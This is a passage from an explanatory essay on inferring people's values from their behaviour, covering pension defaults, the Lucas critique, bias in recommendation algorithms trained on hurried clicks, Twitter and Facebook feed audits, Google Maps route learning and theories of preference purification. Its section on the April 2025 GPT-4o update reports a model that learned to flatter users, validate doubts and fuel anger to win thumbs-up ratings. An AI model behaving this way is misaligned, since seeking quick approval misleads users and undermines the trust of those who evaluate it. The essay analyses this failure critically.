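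Some of the plans also had automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate at set dates unless she opts out. This increased saving by about 0.3% of income. Only 40% of the employees with this default accepted the first increase on its scheduled date, and more opted out later. In companies that introduced both features at once, the gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change was initially estimated at 3.5% of income. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that the estimate fell to 0.8% when Choi and colleagues replaced optimistic assumptions with employees' actual behaviour.

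The early studies were right that defaults had a large effect on who joined, but wrong to expect the extra saving to last when people could change jobs, take money out and reconsider. By then the policy had spread widely. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* notes that a 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically and to raise their contributions over time by default.

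Only part of the decline fits the explanation that these employees never wanted to save. Someone who opts out of an increase has at least made an active choice, but she may have wanted to keep saving at her current rate, or disliked seeing her take-home pay fall. The other causes are even weaker evidence of employees' values. Some employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. An employee who withdraws money after losing her job may care a great deal about retirement but need the money for rent.

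### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a general problem, now known as the *Lucas critique*, with using past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. People choose their decision rules to suit the policies they live under, so the rules change when the policies do. A statistical model will then give wrong predictions, however well it fits the old behaviour.

The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if a government tries this for long, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and allow for it when they agree on wages, and the old relationship breaks down.

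Many economists responded by estimating people's preferences instead of their decision rules, as in the study of Danish car taxes described at the start. They assumed that a change in policy would change the rules but not the preferences.

The approach works less well for someone who uses a heuristic, because the estimated preferences may include part of the heuristic. An economist who sees a taxi driver stop at $270 could infer that the driver values money less beyond that amount. If the driver's target depends on what she expects to earn, this "preference" changes as soon as fares rise, and is no safer to rely on than the stopping rule. An economist who sees an employee give up $300 to avoid a form might conclude that switching costs the employee at least that much. That estimate may be useless if the employer replaces the form with a button on the employee's phone.

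People may also fail to adopt the new rule the economist has worked out for them. Lucas's argument assumes they adjust well. If the diner keeps choosing green dishes in canteen B, a crude model fitted to her old choices predicts her new ones better than a model that has her preferences right but assumes she plans optimally.

A partial solution is to model how the heuristic changes. Thakral and Tô do this by estimating how quickly a driver's target adapts, and their model should transfer better than one with a fixed target of $270. But the speed of adaptation could also depend on the environment. A driver in a city where one busy hour usually leads to another might learn to raise her target faster. Without data from such a city, an economist would have to assume that the speed stays the same.

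Field data can rule out some explanations of how people choose, such as the idea that most drivers work to a fixed daily target. But a driver might stop because she is satisfied with her day's earnings or because she is following a rule that costs her money. If both explanations predict the same stopping times, records of those times can't distinguish between them. It would help to know whether she would welcome a message on busy evenings telling her how much she could earn by staying out another hour.

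## What happened when algorithms acted on values read from quick choices?

A recommendation algorithm that misinterprets a click immediately changes what the person sees next, whereas an economist who misinterprets a taxi driver's stopping times makes a wrong forecast. Companies run such algorithms for billions of people, and many of the choices the algorithms learn from, such as liking a post or giving an answer a thumbs-up, take only a second or two.

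### Choosing films in a hurry

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked whether algorithms learn more prejudice from hurried choices than from careful ones. In their model, a person who values a post at u clicks on it with log odds of u if its author belongs to her own group, and u(1 − b) if not. The bias b is larger when she chooses quickly.

Suppose u is 1, and b is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.5 when she hurries. She clicks on own-group posts 73% of the time. She clicks on equally good posts by outsiders 71% of the time at leisure, but only 62% of the time in a hurry. An algorithm that treats clicks as a measure of value will underrate the outsiders' posts, especially if it learned from hurried clicks. (The formula suits only posts she likes. If u is negative, the bias makes her *more* likely to click on an outsider's post.)

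To test the idea, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review under a name, such as "Amanda A.", that suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random. A film counted as own-group if the name suggested the participant's own race or gender. About half the participants had five minutes, were told that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds, which one of them called "kind of scary". The others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the unhurried group 5.7, a modest difference.

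The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Each used ten facts about the film, the recommender and the person to predict how likely the person was to choose the film. Both algorithms ranked films for the same people, whose choices were not used in training. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men, which made it simpler to define a participant's group.

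| Advantage of films with an own-group name | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: how often people chose them | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Experiment 1: place in the algorithm's ranking | 1.0 slots | 2.7 slots |
| Experiment 2: how often people chose them | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: place in the algorithm's ranking | 1.9 slots | 3.3 slots |

In the first experiment, people chose roughly 19% of the films they saw, and rushing them increased their preference for own-group names by about two percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives the preference among unhurried people as 1.4 points, which would make the effect of rushing a little smaller. In the second experiment, rushing had no detectable effect on people's choices, yet the algorithm trained on the rushed choices still favoured own-group names more.

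Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves, because its predictions average out most of the noise in individual choices. Ranking can also magnify a small difference. If many films have nearly the same predicted popularity, a slight advantage for own-group names moves a film up several places.

The point about magnification is sound, but the one about detection is weaker than it looks, because averaging also preserves accidents in the training data. Agan and colleagues illustrate the detection point with a simulation in which own-group posts get slightly more clicks. In samples of 500, the average p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) falls from 0.12 for the clicks to 0.015 for the algorithm's predictions. The average gap between the groups is the same in both, and only the scatter around it shrinks.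 If the groups didn't differ at all, the same procedure would still find a "significant" difference about 70% of the time. The algorithms in the second experiment may therefore have learned something that was true only of the people in that sample.

A biased ranking can affect what people choose, even when the bias is accidental. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films in a hurry. Those who saw the films in random order chose own-group films about 1 point more often than other films. Others saw the order the algorithm had produced from the second experiment's rushed choices. That order placed own-group films about eight slots higher, and the gap among these men was about 4 points, presumably because people start at the top of a list and stop before the end.

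Rushing people changed their choices in one experiment but not in the other, so larger tests would help. Agan's 2025 registration of new *Automating Automaticity* experiments describes two such tests, each with 1,600 white men. The rushed group has five minutes in one test and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. Each test is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size found in the first experiment. As of March 2026, the registry listed no results.

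### Two algorithms at Facebook

Agan and colleagues also examined two algorithms that Facebook was already using. News Feed ranks posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. People probably think less before reacting to a post than before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, people described their decisions about friends as more deliberate on all nine measures, though the overall difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

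In 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts in their feed. The interviewer noted the apparent race of the person who had posted each one. For 436 of these users, the interviewer also went through 60 suggested friends.

Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher. Posts ranked 1.69 slots higher for each standard deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see them. Users rated posts by people of their own race and of other races about equally, so a ranking based on their ratings would have favoured neither. In People You May Know, the researchers detected no advantage for the user's own race and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 slots.

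The researchers repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 slots higher. The estimate for People You May Know was about a fifth of a slot, but it was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of 0.84 slots. The Indian results are therefore clearer evidence of a bias in News Feed than of a difference between the two algorithms.

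Users might have hidden a preference for their own group when they rated posts. This seems unlikely to explain the results, because when the interviewers asked 50 participants what the study was about, nobody mentioned race. It is harder to be sure that automatic behaviour explains the difference between the algorithms, since they differ in other ways too:

- Users rated how much they *wanted to see* a post, but how *familiar* they were with a suggested friend. Someone can know two people equally well and want only one of them as a friend, so the two comparisons don't hold the same thing constant.
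- People You May Know may rely heavily on mutual friends. Suggested friends of other races had slightly more of these on average than those of the user's own race, 24 compared with 22.
- News Feed may favour close friends, who are often of the same race. The advantage remained when the researchers set family members aside in a smaller sample, but they report no similar check for close friends.
- The audit covered only the order of the first 60 items. If an algorithm had left out most people of other races before ranking the rest, its order could still have looked fair.

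Agan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate automatic behaviour and that they couldn't inspect Facebook's algorithms. The audit is good evidence that News Feed gave people's own group an advantage they hadn't asked for, but only suggestive evidence that quick reactions were the cause.

### Posts people react to and posts they want

Economists distinguish people's *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want, from the preferences their behaviour seems to reveal. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X). In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

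For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked the user about each one, including whether she wanted to see posts like it.

Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than the political posts among the newest ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest posts first. A designer who judged the algorithm by time spent would have thought it was giving people what they wanted.

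Milli and colleagues then built a third selection from the same posts by taking the ten that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, where following users' ratings would have reduced the advantage of their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, not just in quick reactions. But they selected from only about 20 posts per user, and users might have welcomed civil posts by opponents if there had been more of them. The effects on readers' feelings may also not last. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking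 algorithms on polarisation over up to three months.

A later study of X suggests that algorithms also misread engagement for reasons other than the speed of users' choices. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how much 715 American users cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The values in posts from accounts they followed tended to match their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote values that conflicted with the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study the algorithm was slightly aligned with Republicans' values.

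Users' likes and reposts aligned fairly well with their values, but their replies were almost uncorrelated with them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

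If this explanation is right, replies were a worse guide to what users value than likes, even though writing a reply takes more thought than tapping a heart. On this account, a user deliberately replies to say that a post is wrong, but the algorithm treats her reply as a request for more posts like it. The explanation is still untested, and the data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people.

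### Thumbs-up for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In a first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company describes some things in it as facts:

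- The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data.
- OpenAI's tests of behaviour before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage, and it released the update because of the users' positive response.

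OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" made the problem worse. This is plausible, and it fits Xing's point that a habit of favouring certain answers can outweigh a real difference in quality. But neither account reports results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

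The trial with users could not easily have caught the problem, because OpenAI judged it by thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win quick approval would do well in a trial that measured quick approval, just as a system that maximises greenness looks nearly faultless in canteen A. The expert testers relied on their impressions instead, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

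Some users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have wanted reassurance and been glad of it, so their ratings weren't necessarily mistakes. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model fell short of the company's own expectations, which user feedback had partly shaped. It published no survey of whether the people who had approved of the answers later changed their minds.

### Why did Google Maps do better?

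The route preferences that researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips are the main success among these cases. The reported 16 to 24% improvement in route quality refers only to how often the app's suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that an older method based on travel time and hand-designed penalties matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, while the inferred preferences matched 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. The 24% is for two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities.

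The new method predicts people's routes better, but this doesn't show whether they were happier with those routes. Judged only by behaviour, Twitter's algorithm also succeeded, since people spent more time on the site. The trips also came from people who were using the app to navigate, and some of them may have followed its directions out of habit. But this alone can't explain the improvement, because if people had simply followed the old method's directions, the old method would have predicted their routes better.

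The system probably benefited a good deal from staying close to the observed environment. It applied the inferred preferences to the same road network where people had made the trips. It also used separate models for different regions, so it never needed the preferences of drivers in one region to plan a trip in another.

New destinations are a relatively easy test of transfer. An inferred reward function can differ from the true one by potential shaping, but as explained earlier, the added rewards cancel out along a route. The Google Maps model has no discounting, so what remains is the same for every route between two places. A reward function with this error therefore still picks the best route for any trip on the existing roads, including trips nobody has made.

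A new road would be harder to handle. Suppose the old road home from a junction takes 5 minutes and so should score −5. The inferred reward wrongly adds 10 points for reaching the junction and subtracts them on the old road, which therefore scores −15. These errors cancel on existing routes, so they do no harm there. Then the city opens a second road home from the junction, which takes 7 minutes. Nobody has driven on it yet, so the system scores it −7 from its travel time alone. Since −7 is higher than −15, the system sends everyone the slower way. Google's system is partly protected against this because it calculates rewards from features that new roads also have, such as travel time, surface and speed limit.

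But staying close to the observed environment can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook and Twitter also acted on the same platforms where they had recorded people's behaviour. The kind of choice probably matters too. A driver who takes a bad route is soon stuck in traffic and can choose better the next day, while someone who spends ten minutes arguing with a stranger gets no such clear sign that she would have preferred to see something else. Nobody seems to have asked drivers about their routes as Milli and colleagues asked users about posts, so Google Maps may also look better partly because researchers have tested it less severely.

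### Misread choices or a changed environment?

We can separate the two kinds of harm by asking how well a system would have served people if nothing around them had changed. The system that wrongly maximised greenness lost the diner 10 points even in canteen A, purely because it misread her. Moving to canteen B increased her loss by another 70 points, although the misreading was the same.

The harm Agan and colleagues found in News Feed is mostly of the first kind. The users, their friends and the sorts of post were the same when Facebook recorded people's reactions and when it acted on them. The same is true of the political posts on Twitter, at least in the short run. Over time, people may learn to write what the algorithm promotes, and users may follow accounts it has shown them. As Milli and colleagues point out, the newest posts from those accounts may then be angrier than they would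 otherwise be. If so, a comparison with the newest posts would understate the algorithm's effect.

The third film experiment shows how each of the two kinds of harm can worsen the other. The men preferred own-group names by about 1 point when the order was random and by about 4 when the algorithm had set it, so most of the 4-point preference came from the algorithm's ordering. Training a new algorithm on these later choices would give it much stronger evidence of a preference for own-group names than the first one had, although nobody's tastes had changed. An observer who ignored pension defaults would similarly mistake the effect of the default for savers' preferences.

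GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify. Users may always have rated agreeable answers above helpful ones, in which case the ratings were misleading from the start. Or the ratings may have been a fair guide to the older model's answers, where OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. In that case, they became misleading only when training pushed the model towards more flattering answers than users had been rating. People had also started using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI says that many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and a quick thumbs-up may be a worse guide to advice on leaving a marriage than to a recipe. OpenAI could investigate by asking people, some weeks after they rated the older model's answers, which answers had helped them. If their thumbs-up ratings had gone mainly to flattering answers rather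 than useful ones, the ratings were already misleading before the model changed.

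## What could tell a value apart from a rule of thumb?

OpenAI could ask people weeks later which answers had helped them, but it would have to trust their later judgement over the quick thumbs-up. Only a normative assumption can justify that trust, since every reward function fits every record of behaviour. Researchers have looked for such an assumption in the environment that a rule of thumb suits and in the judgements people reach on reflection. Others doubt that people have fixed preferences for a system to find.

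### Treating the rule as a good use of limited thought

Thinking takes time and effort, so a crude rule can be the sensible choice even for someone who could work out a better answer. *Resource rationality* is the hypothesis that people use whichever heuristic has the highest value of

expected reward − expected cost of thinking

in the environment they have adapted to. Nobody has to do this calculation, because evolution, upbringing or practice may have settled on the rule long before.

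If the hypothesis is true of someone, an observer can reason backwards from her rule to her goal:

1. For each goal she might have, work out which rule would serve it best in that environment, after subtracting the cost of thinking.
2. Keep only the goals for which the answer is the rule she actually uses.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that assuming people are trying to do well may avoid the problem that makes a preference for simplicity fail. This approach allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices made after longer thought.

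In canteen A, suppose the healthier dish is worth 1 point to the diner and reading the nutrition labels takes effort worth 0.15 points. Going by colour takes no effort and gives her 0.9 points on average, while reading labels gives her 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If she wants health, colour is the better rule. If she wanted unhealthy food, she could avoid green dishes just as easily and get the unhealthier dish 90 times in 100, instead of the 10 she gets by choosing green. The assumption therefore rules out the reversed reading, which neither further observation nor a preference for simplicity could do.

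It doesn't rule out the greenness reading, because someone who loves green food would also take the green dish without checking any labels. The two goals coincided so often in canteen A that the same rule was best for both.

An observer could separate them by making it easier to judge which dish is healthier. If the canteen prints a large health score beside each dish, checking it might subtract only 0.05 points. A diner who wants health now does better by using the scores, at 0.95 points, and should start taking the other dish in the ten pairs where it is healthier. A diner who loves green food has no reason to check them. The food stays the same, so this test avoids some of the problems of moving her to a new canteen, though she may still follow her old rule out of habit.

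Even a perfectly resource-rational person's choices reveal her values only within limits. Suppose the diner chooses dishes by colour in canteen A, and by reading labels in canteen B once she has adjusted to it. Let v be the value of the healthier dish and c the effort of reading labels.

- In A, colour earns 0.9v and labels earn v − c, so c is at least 0.1v.
- In B, the best effortless rule is to avoid green, which earns 0.8v, so c is at most 0.2v.

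The healthier dish is therefore worth between five and ten times the effort of reading the labels, and her choices don't narrow this further. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives inequalities of this kind for someone who puts effort into getting more accurate information before acting. A person's choices satisfy the inequalities if and only if they fit that description, and the inequalities then give a set of possible values for the rewards and the effort. In the paper, the person's rewards can also differ between environments, so an observer would have to assume that they stay the same to use them in a new one.

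The weak point of the argument is its assumption about how much effort thinking takes. If avoiding green dishes took the diner more than 0.8 points of effort, taking them would be the better rule even if she wanted to be unhealthy. That much effort is implausible, but an observer who is free to assume any amount can make almost any account of her values fit her choices. Measuring effort separately, for example by timing people's decisions, would help. Psychologists who use resource rationality usually start from a known goal and adjust the assumed effort until the predicted rule matches what people do. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the effort could adjust either one to get a match.

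### Which environment does the rule suit?

The observer also needs to know what the person's environment was like. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) estimated this with a language model. The researchers had it name quantities that go together in real life, such as calorie intake and weight, and then make up plausible values. In about 10,000 such problems, roughly 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. A neural network trained on the problems, without any human answers, learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do.

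The researchers then studied choices between two options described by several cues. Earlier experiments by Binz and colleagues had found that people use different rules depending on what they know about the cues. The researchers asked the language model for about 7,000 problems matching each situation and trained a separate network on each set.

| What the chooser knows about the cues | Rule that people and the network used |
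|---|---|
| Their order of importance | Rely mostly on one cue |
| Which direction each one points | Weight all cues about equally |
| Neither | Weigh the cues unequally |

When people knew neither, the network explained their choices better than four rival models did for an estimated 73% of participants with two cues and 63% with four cues.

These rules emerged without anyone programming them in, which is impressive. But the researchers had told the language model which structure to give the problems in the first two rows, and networks trained on hand-made problems learned the same three rules. Jagadish and colleagues also say that their models largely ignore the limits of human thought, so the models are a better test of whether people fit their environment than of whether people save effort. The larger gap for inferring values is that the researchers supplied the goal of answering correctly.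 They derived a rule from a goal and an environment, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach could recover the goal from the rule.

A language model's idea of everyday life is also an average, whereas a person's rules come from their own history. Take a man who always finishes what is on his plate. If he learned this in a home where food was short, the rule made sure he got enough to eat, but if he learned it at his grandmother's table, it may have kept her happy. At a hotel buffet, neither goal gives him a reason to keep eating once he is full, unless he wants to please a cook who is watching. The observer has to know where he learned the rule to tell which goal it served.

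### Can evolution supply the answer?

One proposal for AI alignment defines human values as the dispositions about outcomes that evolution gave us. This is attractive because evolutionary psychology tries to explain why people value what they do, and it predicts that they will go wrong where modern life differs from the conditions of our ancestors. For example, a taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit and now leads them to soft drinks. The proposal also gives AI systems a scientific question to work on, so nobody has to settle moral philosophy first.

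One objection is that evolution's "goal" of leaving descendants isn't a person's goal. People use contraception without feeling they have made a mistake. Defenders can reply that our values are the likings themselves, not the reproductive success that produced them. But then a liking for sugar is a value too, and the theory doesn't settle whether a system should serve the soft drink or the fruit. The proposal's answer to such cases is to go by what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That may be a good answer, but it rests on considered judgement rather than evolution.

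Goals that coincided in the canteen also coincided in the ancestral environment, where ripe fruit supplied sweetness, energy and vitamins together. A system that infers from people's liking for sweetness that they want energy might serve them cream, while one that infers that they want vitamins might serve oranges. Knowing exactly what our ancestors ate wouldn't settle which inference is right.

Evolutionary hypotheses about behaviour are also much easier to invent than to test, and evolved dispositions rank only some outcomes. They may firmly rank survival above extinction, which is worth having in a powerful AI system, but many reward functions share that ranking and still differ on everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch.

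### Trusting people's considered judgement

Most people would probably start with a simpler method, giving a person's careful choices, and the ones she doesn't regret, more weight than her hasty ones. The argument is that she corrects mistakes when she has time to notice them, so the choices she stands by after reflection are more likely to show what she values.

Some choices are easy to recognise as mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Nearly everyone, including the customers, would call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price.

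In other cases, people can agree that something has gone wrong without knowing what the right choice would have been. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. Students in both groups left with either the mug or money. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to see why being handed a mug should more than double its value. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

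Delaying the outcome doesn't always separate a value from a rule of thumb either. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. An observer can't simply rely on the choices made after lunch, because someone who has just eaten may also underestimate how much she will want an unhealthy snack later.

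Regret has a similar weakness. A person who turns down a risky job and then watches the company succeed may regret a decision that was right given what she knew. Her regret also depends on what she happens to be thinking about, as do people's ratings of their life satisfaction.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, put his own judgement to the test with the Allais paradox. It consists of two choices:

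- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Savage initially preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2.5 million a utility of x. The first preference requires 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x is less than 1.1. The second requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

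Savage then imagined both choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he took, $500,000 each in the first choice and nothing in the second, so he ignored them, and the two choices then looked identical. He kept his first preference and reversed his second.

Savage's careful reflection showed that he had to change something, but it is less clear that it revealed how he had felt about risk all along. Somebody else could accept every step of his reasoning, keep the second preference and reverse the first, which would leave her more willing to take risks.

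### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists have tried to make considered judgement precise without guessing why people choose as they do. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice by the options on offer and by *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a counter, that might sway the chooser but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. They say that a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available.

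Someone who behaved like both groups of students would unambiguously choose the mug over $3, and $8 over the mug. At $5, she keeps the mug if she already owns it and takes the money if she doesn't, so the criterion doesn't rank the mug and $5. Naik (2024) studies what a planner should do when choices conflict across conditions like this. Swapping her mug for $5 is a gain of $1.88 by one valuation and a loss of $2.12 by the other. For a planner who dislikes this kind of risk, more disagreement between the valuations makes a policy less attractive, other things being equal.

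The criterion can't go round in a circle, even when her choices between pairs do. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives an example with three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose a flat-hunter's rule of thumb is to take whichever flat is better on more features, and she picks D over C, E over D, and C over E. If each of these choices were unambiguous, she could never take C, D or E when all three were on offer. But she has to take one. If she takes C, she has chosen it while D was available, so her choice of D over C is no longer unambiguous, and the unambiguous choices no longer form a cycle.

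Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst narrow the remaining ambiguity by deleting suspect choices. In Infante and colleagues' summary, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it or carry out her decision.

In the canteen, an analyst might delete all the choices the diner made without knowing which dish was healthier. If the diner takes the healthier dish whenever somebody reads out the labels, the remaining choices show a clear preference for health. But her ignorance about health is a defect only if health matters to her. If she loves green food, she already knew everything relevant, and the analyst has deleted good evidence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general criticism that someone has to decide what counts as full information or as an ancillary condition, and that this can't be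 determined from the preferences themselves.

The method is still useful, even though the criticism is right. An observer can ask the diner which dish she thinks is healthier, correct her if she is wrong, and see whether she changes her order. If she does, her false belief was affecting her choice. This assumes that she chooses at least as well by her own standards after learning a relevant fact, which is a much weaker assumption than that everybody wants health. It could still fail if she changes her order only because she feels that someone expects her to.

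### Is there a fixed preference underneath?

All of these methods look for a preference that mistakes have hidden. Infante and colleagues call this search *preference purification* and argue that it pictures a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a faulty psychological shell with limited attention and weak self-control. In this picture the inner agent reasons correctly, but nobody explains how its reasoning would produce a complete and consistent set of preferences.

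A thought experiment set in a cafeteria tests whether a person's choices would still depend on how options are presented if he had no defects in reasoning or self-control. Joe chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is an imagined person with the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows everything about how fruit affects his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. If no formula converts health benefits into enjoyment, he may be unable to work out which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even without Joe's limitations, his choices could depend on which food is at the front.

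The argument is strongest where a person has to weigh different goods against each other, and weaker where he relies on a cue such as colour. Whether green dishes are healthier in canteen B is a factual question that SuperReasoner would answer correctly. If the diner wants health, he would stop going by colour there. A system may therefore be able to correct many rules of thumb about means, even if there is no truth about how much cake a person should give up for his health.

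Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can rely on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them. Purified preferences are then a consistent set that she ought to have, whether or not she already has them.

Thoma also argues that even if people ought to be consistent, they may not already have consistent preferences to discover. For example, a flat-hunter is choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. She prefers the first after an annoying journey and the second after seeing landscape photographs at the estate agent's. Perhaps she ought to make up her mind, but it doesn't follow that she already really wants one flat more than the other, because there may be several equally reasonable ways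 to settle the matter. Thoma calls this mistaken inference the precision fallacy.

The practical danger is that analysts fill the gap with their own values. Thoma notes that writers on nudges, which are changes to how people see their options, tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option. A designer who assumes that the diner in the canteen wants health may be doing the same.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids the fallacy because it leaves options unranked when choices conflict. It also doesn't need an inner agent, since *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defines welfare by choice itself, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to check. But this caution limits what the criterion can rank in a new environment. If the diner has never had the chance to choose or refuse the lentils in canteen B, her past choices don't rank them. To rank them,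 a system has to infer what the lentils have in common with dishes she has chosen, and whether she chose those dishes for their health, taste or colour.

### From preferences to reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like this that preferences are the wrong place to start. A preference only records that one option ranks above another. People *construct* many of their preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values, so a system that knows the ranking but not the reasons will struggle with new options. They propose to model a decision in three stages:

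1. **Evaluate.** She judges each dish by separate standards, such as how healthy, tasty and filling it is.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation.
3. **Decide.** She acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps, perhaps with the help of a habit.

The model suits the case where canteen A is at the diner's office and canteen B is at a holiday resort. Suppose she eats lightly at work to stay awake in afternoon meetings. A system that stored a fixed weight for light food would keep ordering salads at the resort, whereas one that represented her reason for eating lightly could infer that it no longer applies.

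The model also allows for choices where weighing the values doesn't rank the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't settle her choice. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

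A defender of reward functions could answer that they can include reasons, for example by scoring each dish for health and taste and letting the weights depend on where she is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a compact formula is useful, and that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Planning a driving route may be one such task. They doubt it works for standards such as helpfulness. Judging whether an action helped somebody requires working out what that person was trying to do, as well as measuring features of the action.

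Finding the reasons is a harder problem. A model with three stages has more parts to adjust than one with a planner and a reward, so choices alone determine it even less. The greenness reading still fits, with colour as one of the diner's standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions may reveal too little, and suggest using language models, which have learned roughly how people use words such as "healthy". This would make it seem more likely that she cares about health than about colour, but only because that is true of most people who write about lunch.

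People also invent reasons for their choices afterwards. The diner may say she eats greens for her health when she began taking them because they were nearest the door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a reason can justify a choice it didn't cause. If she sincerely endorses the reason, a system that acts on it is at least serving something she stands by.

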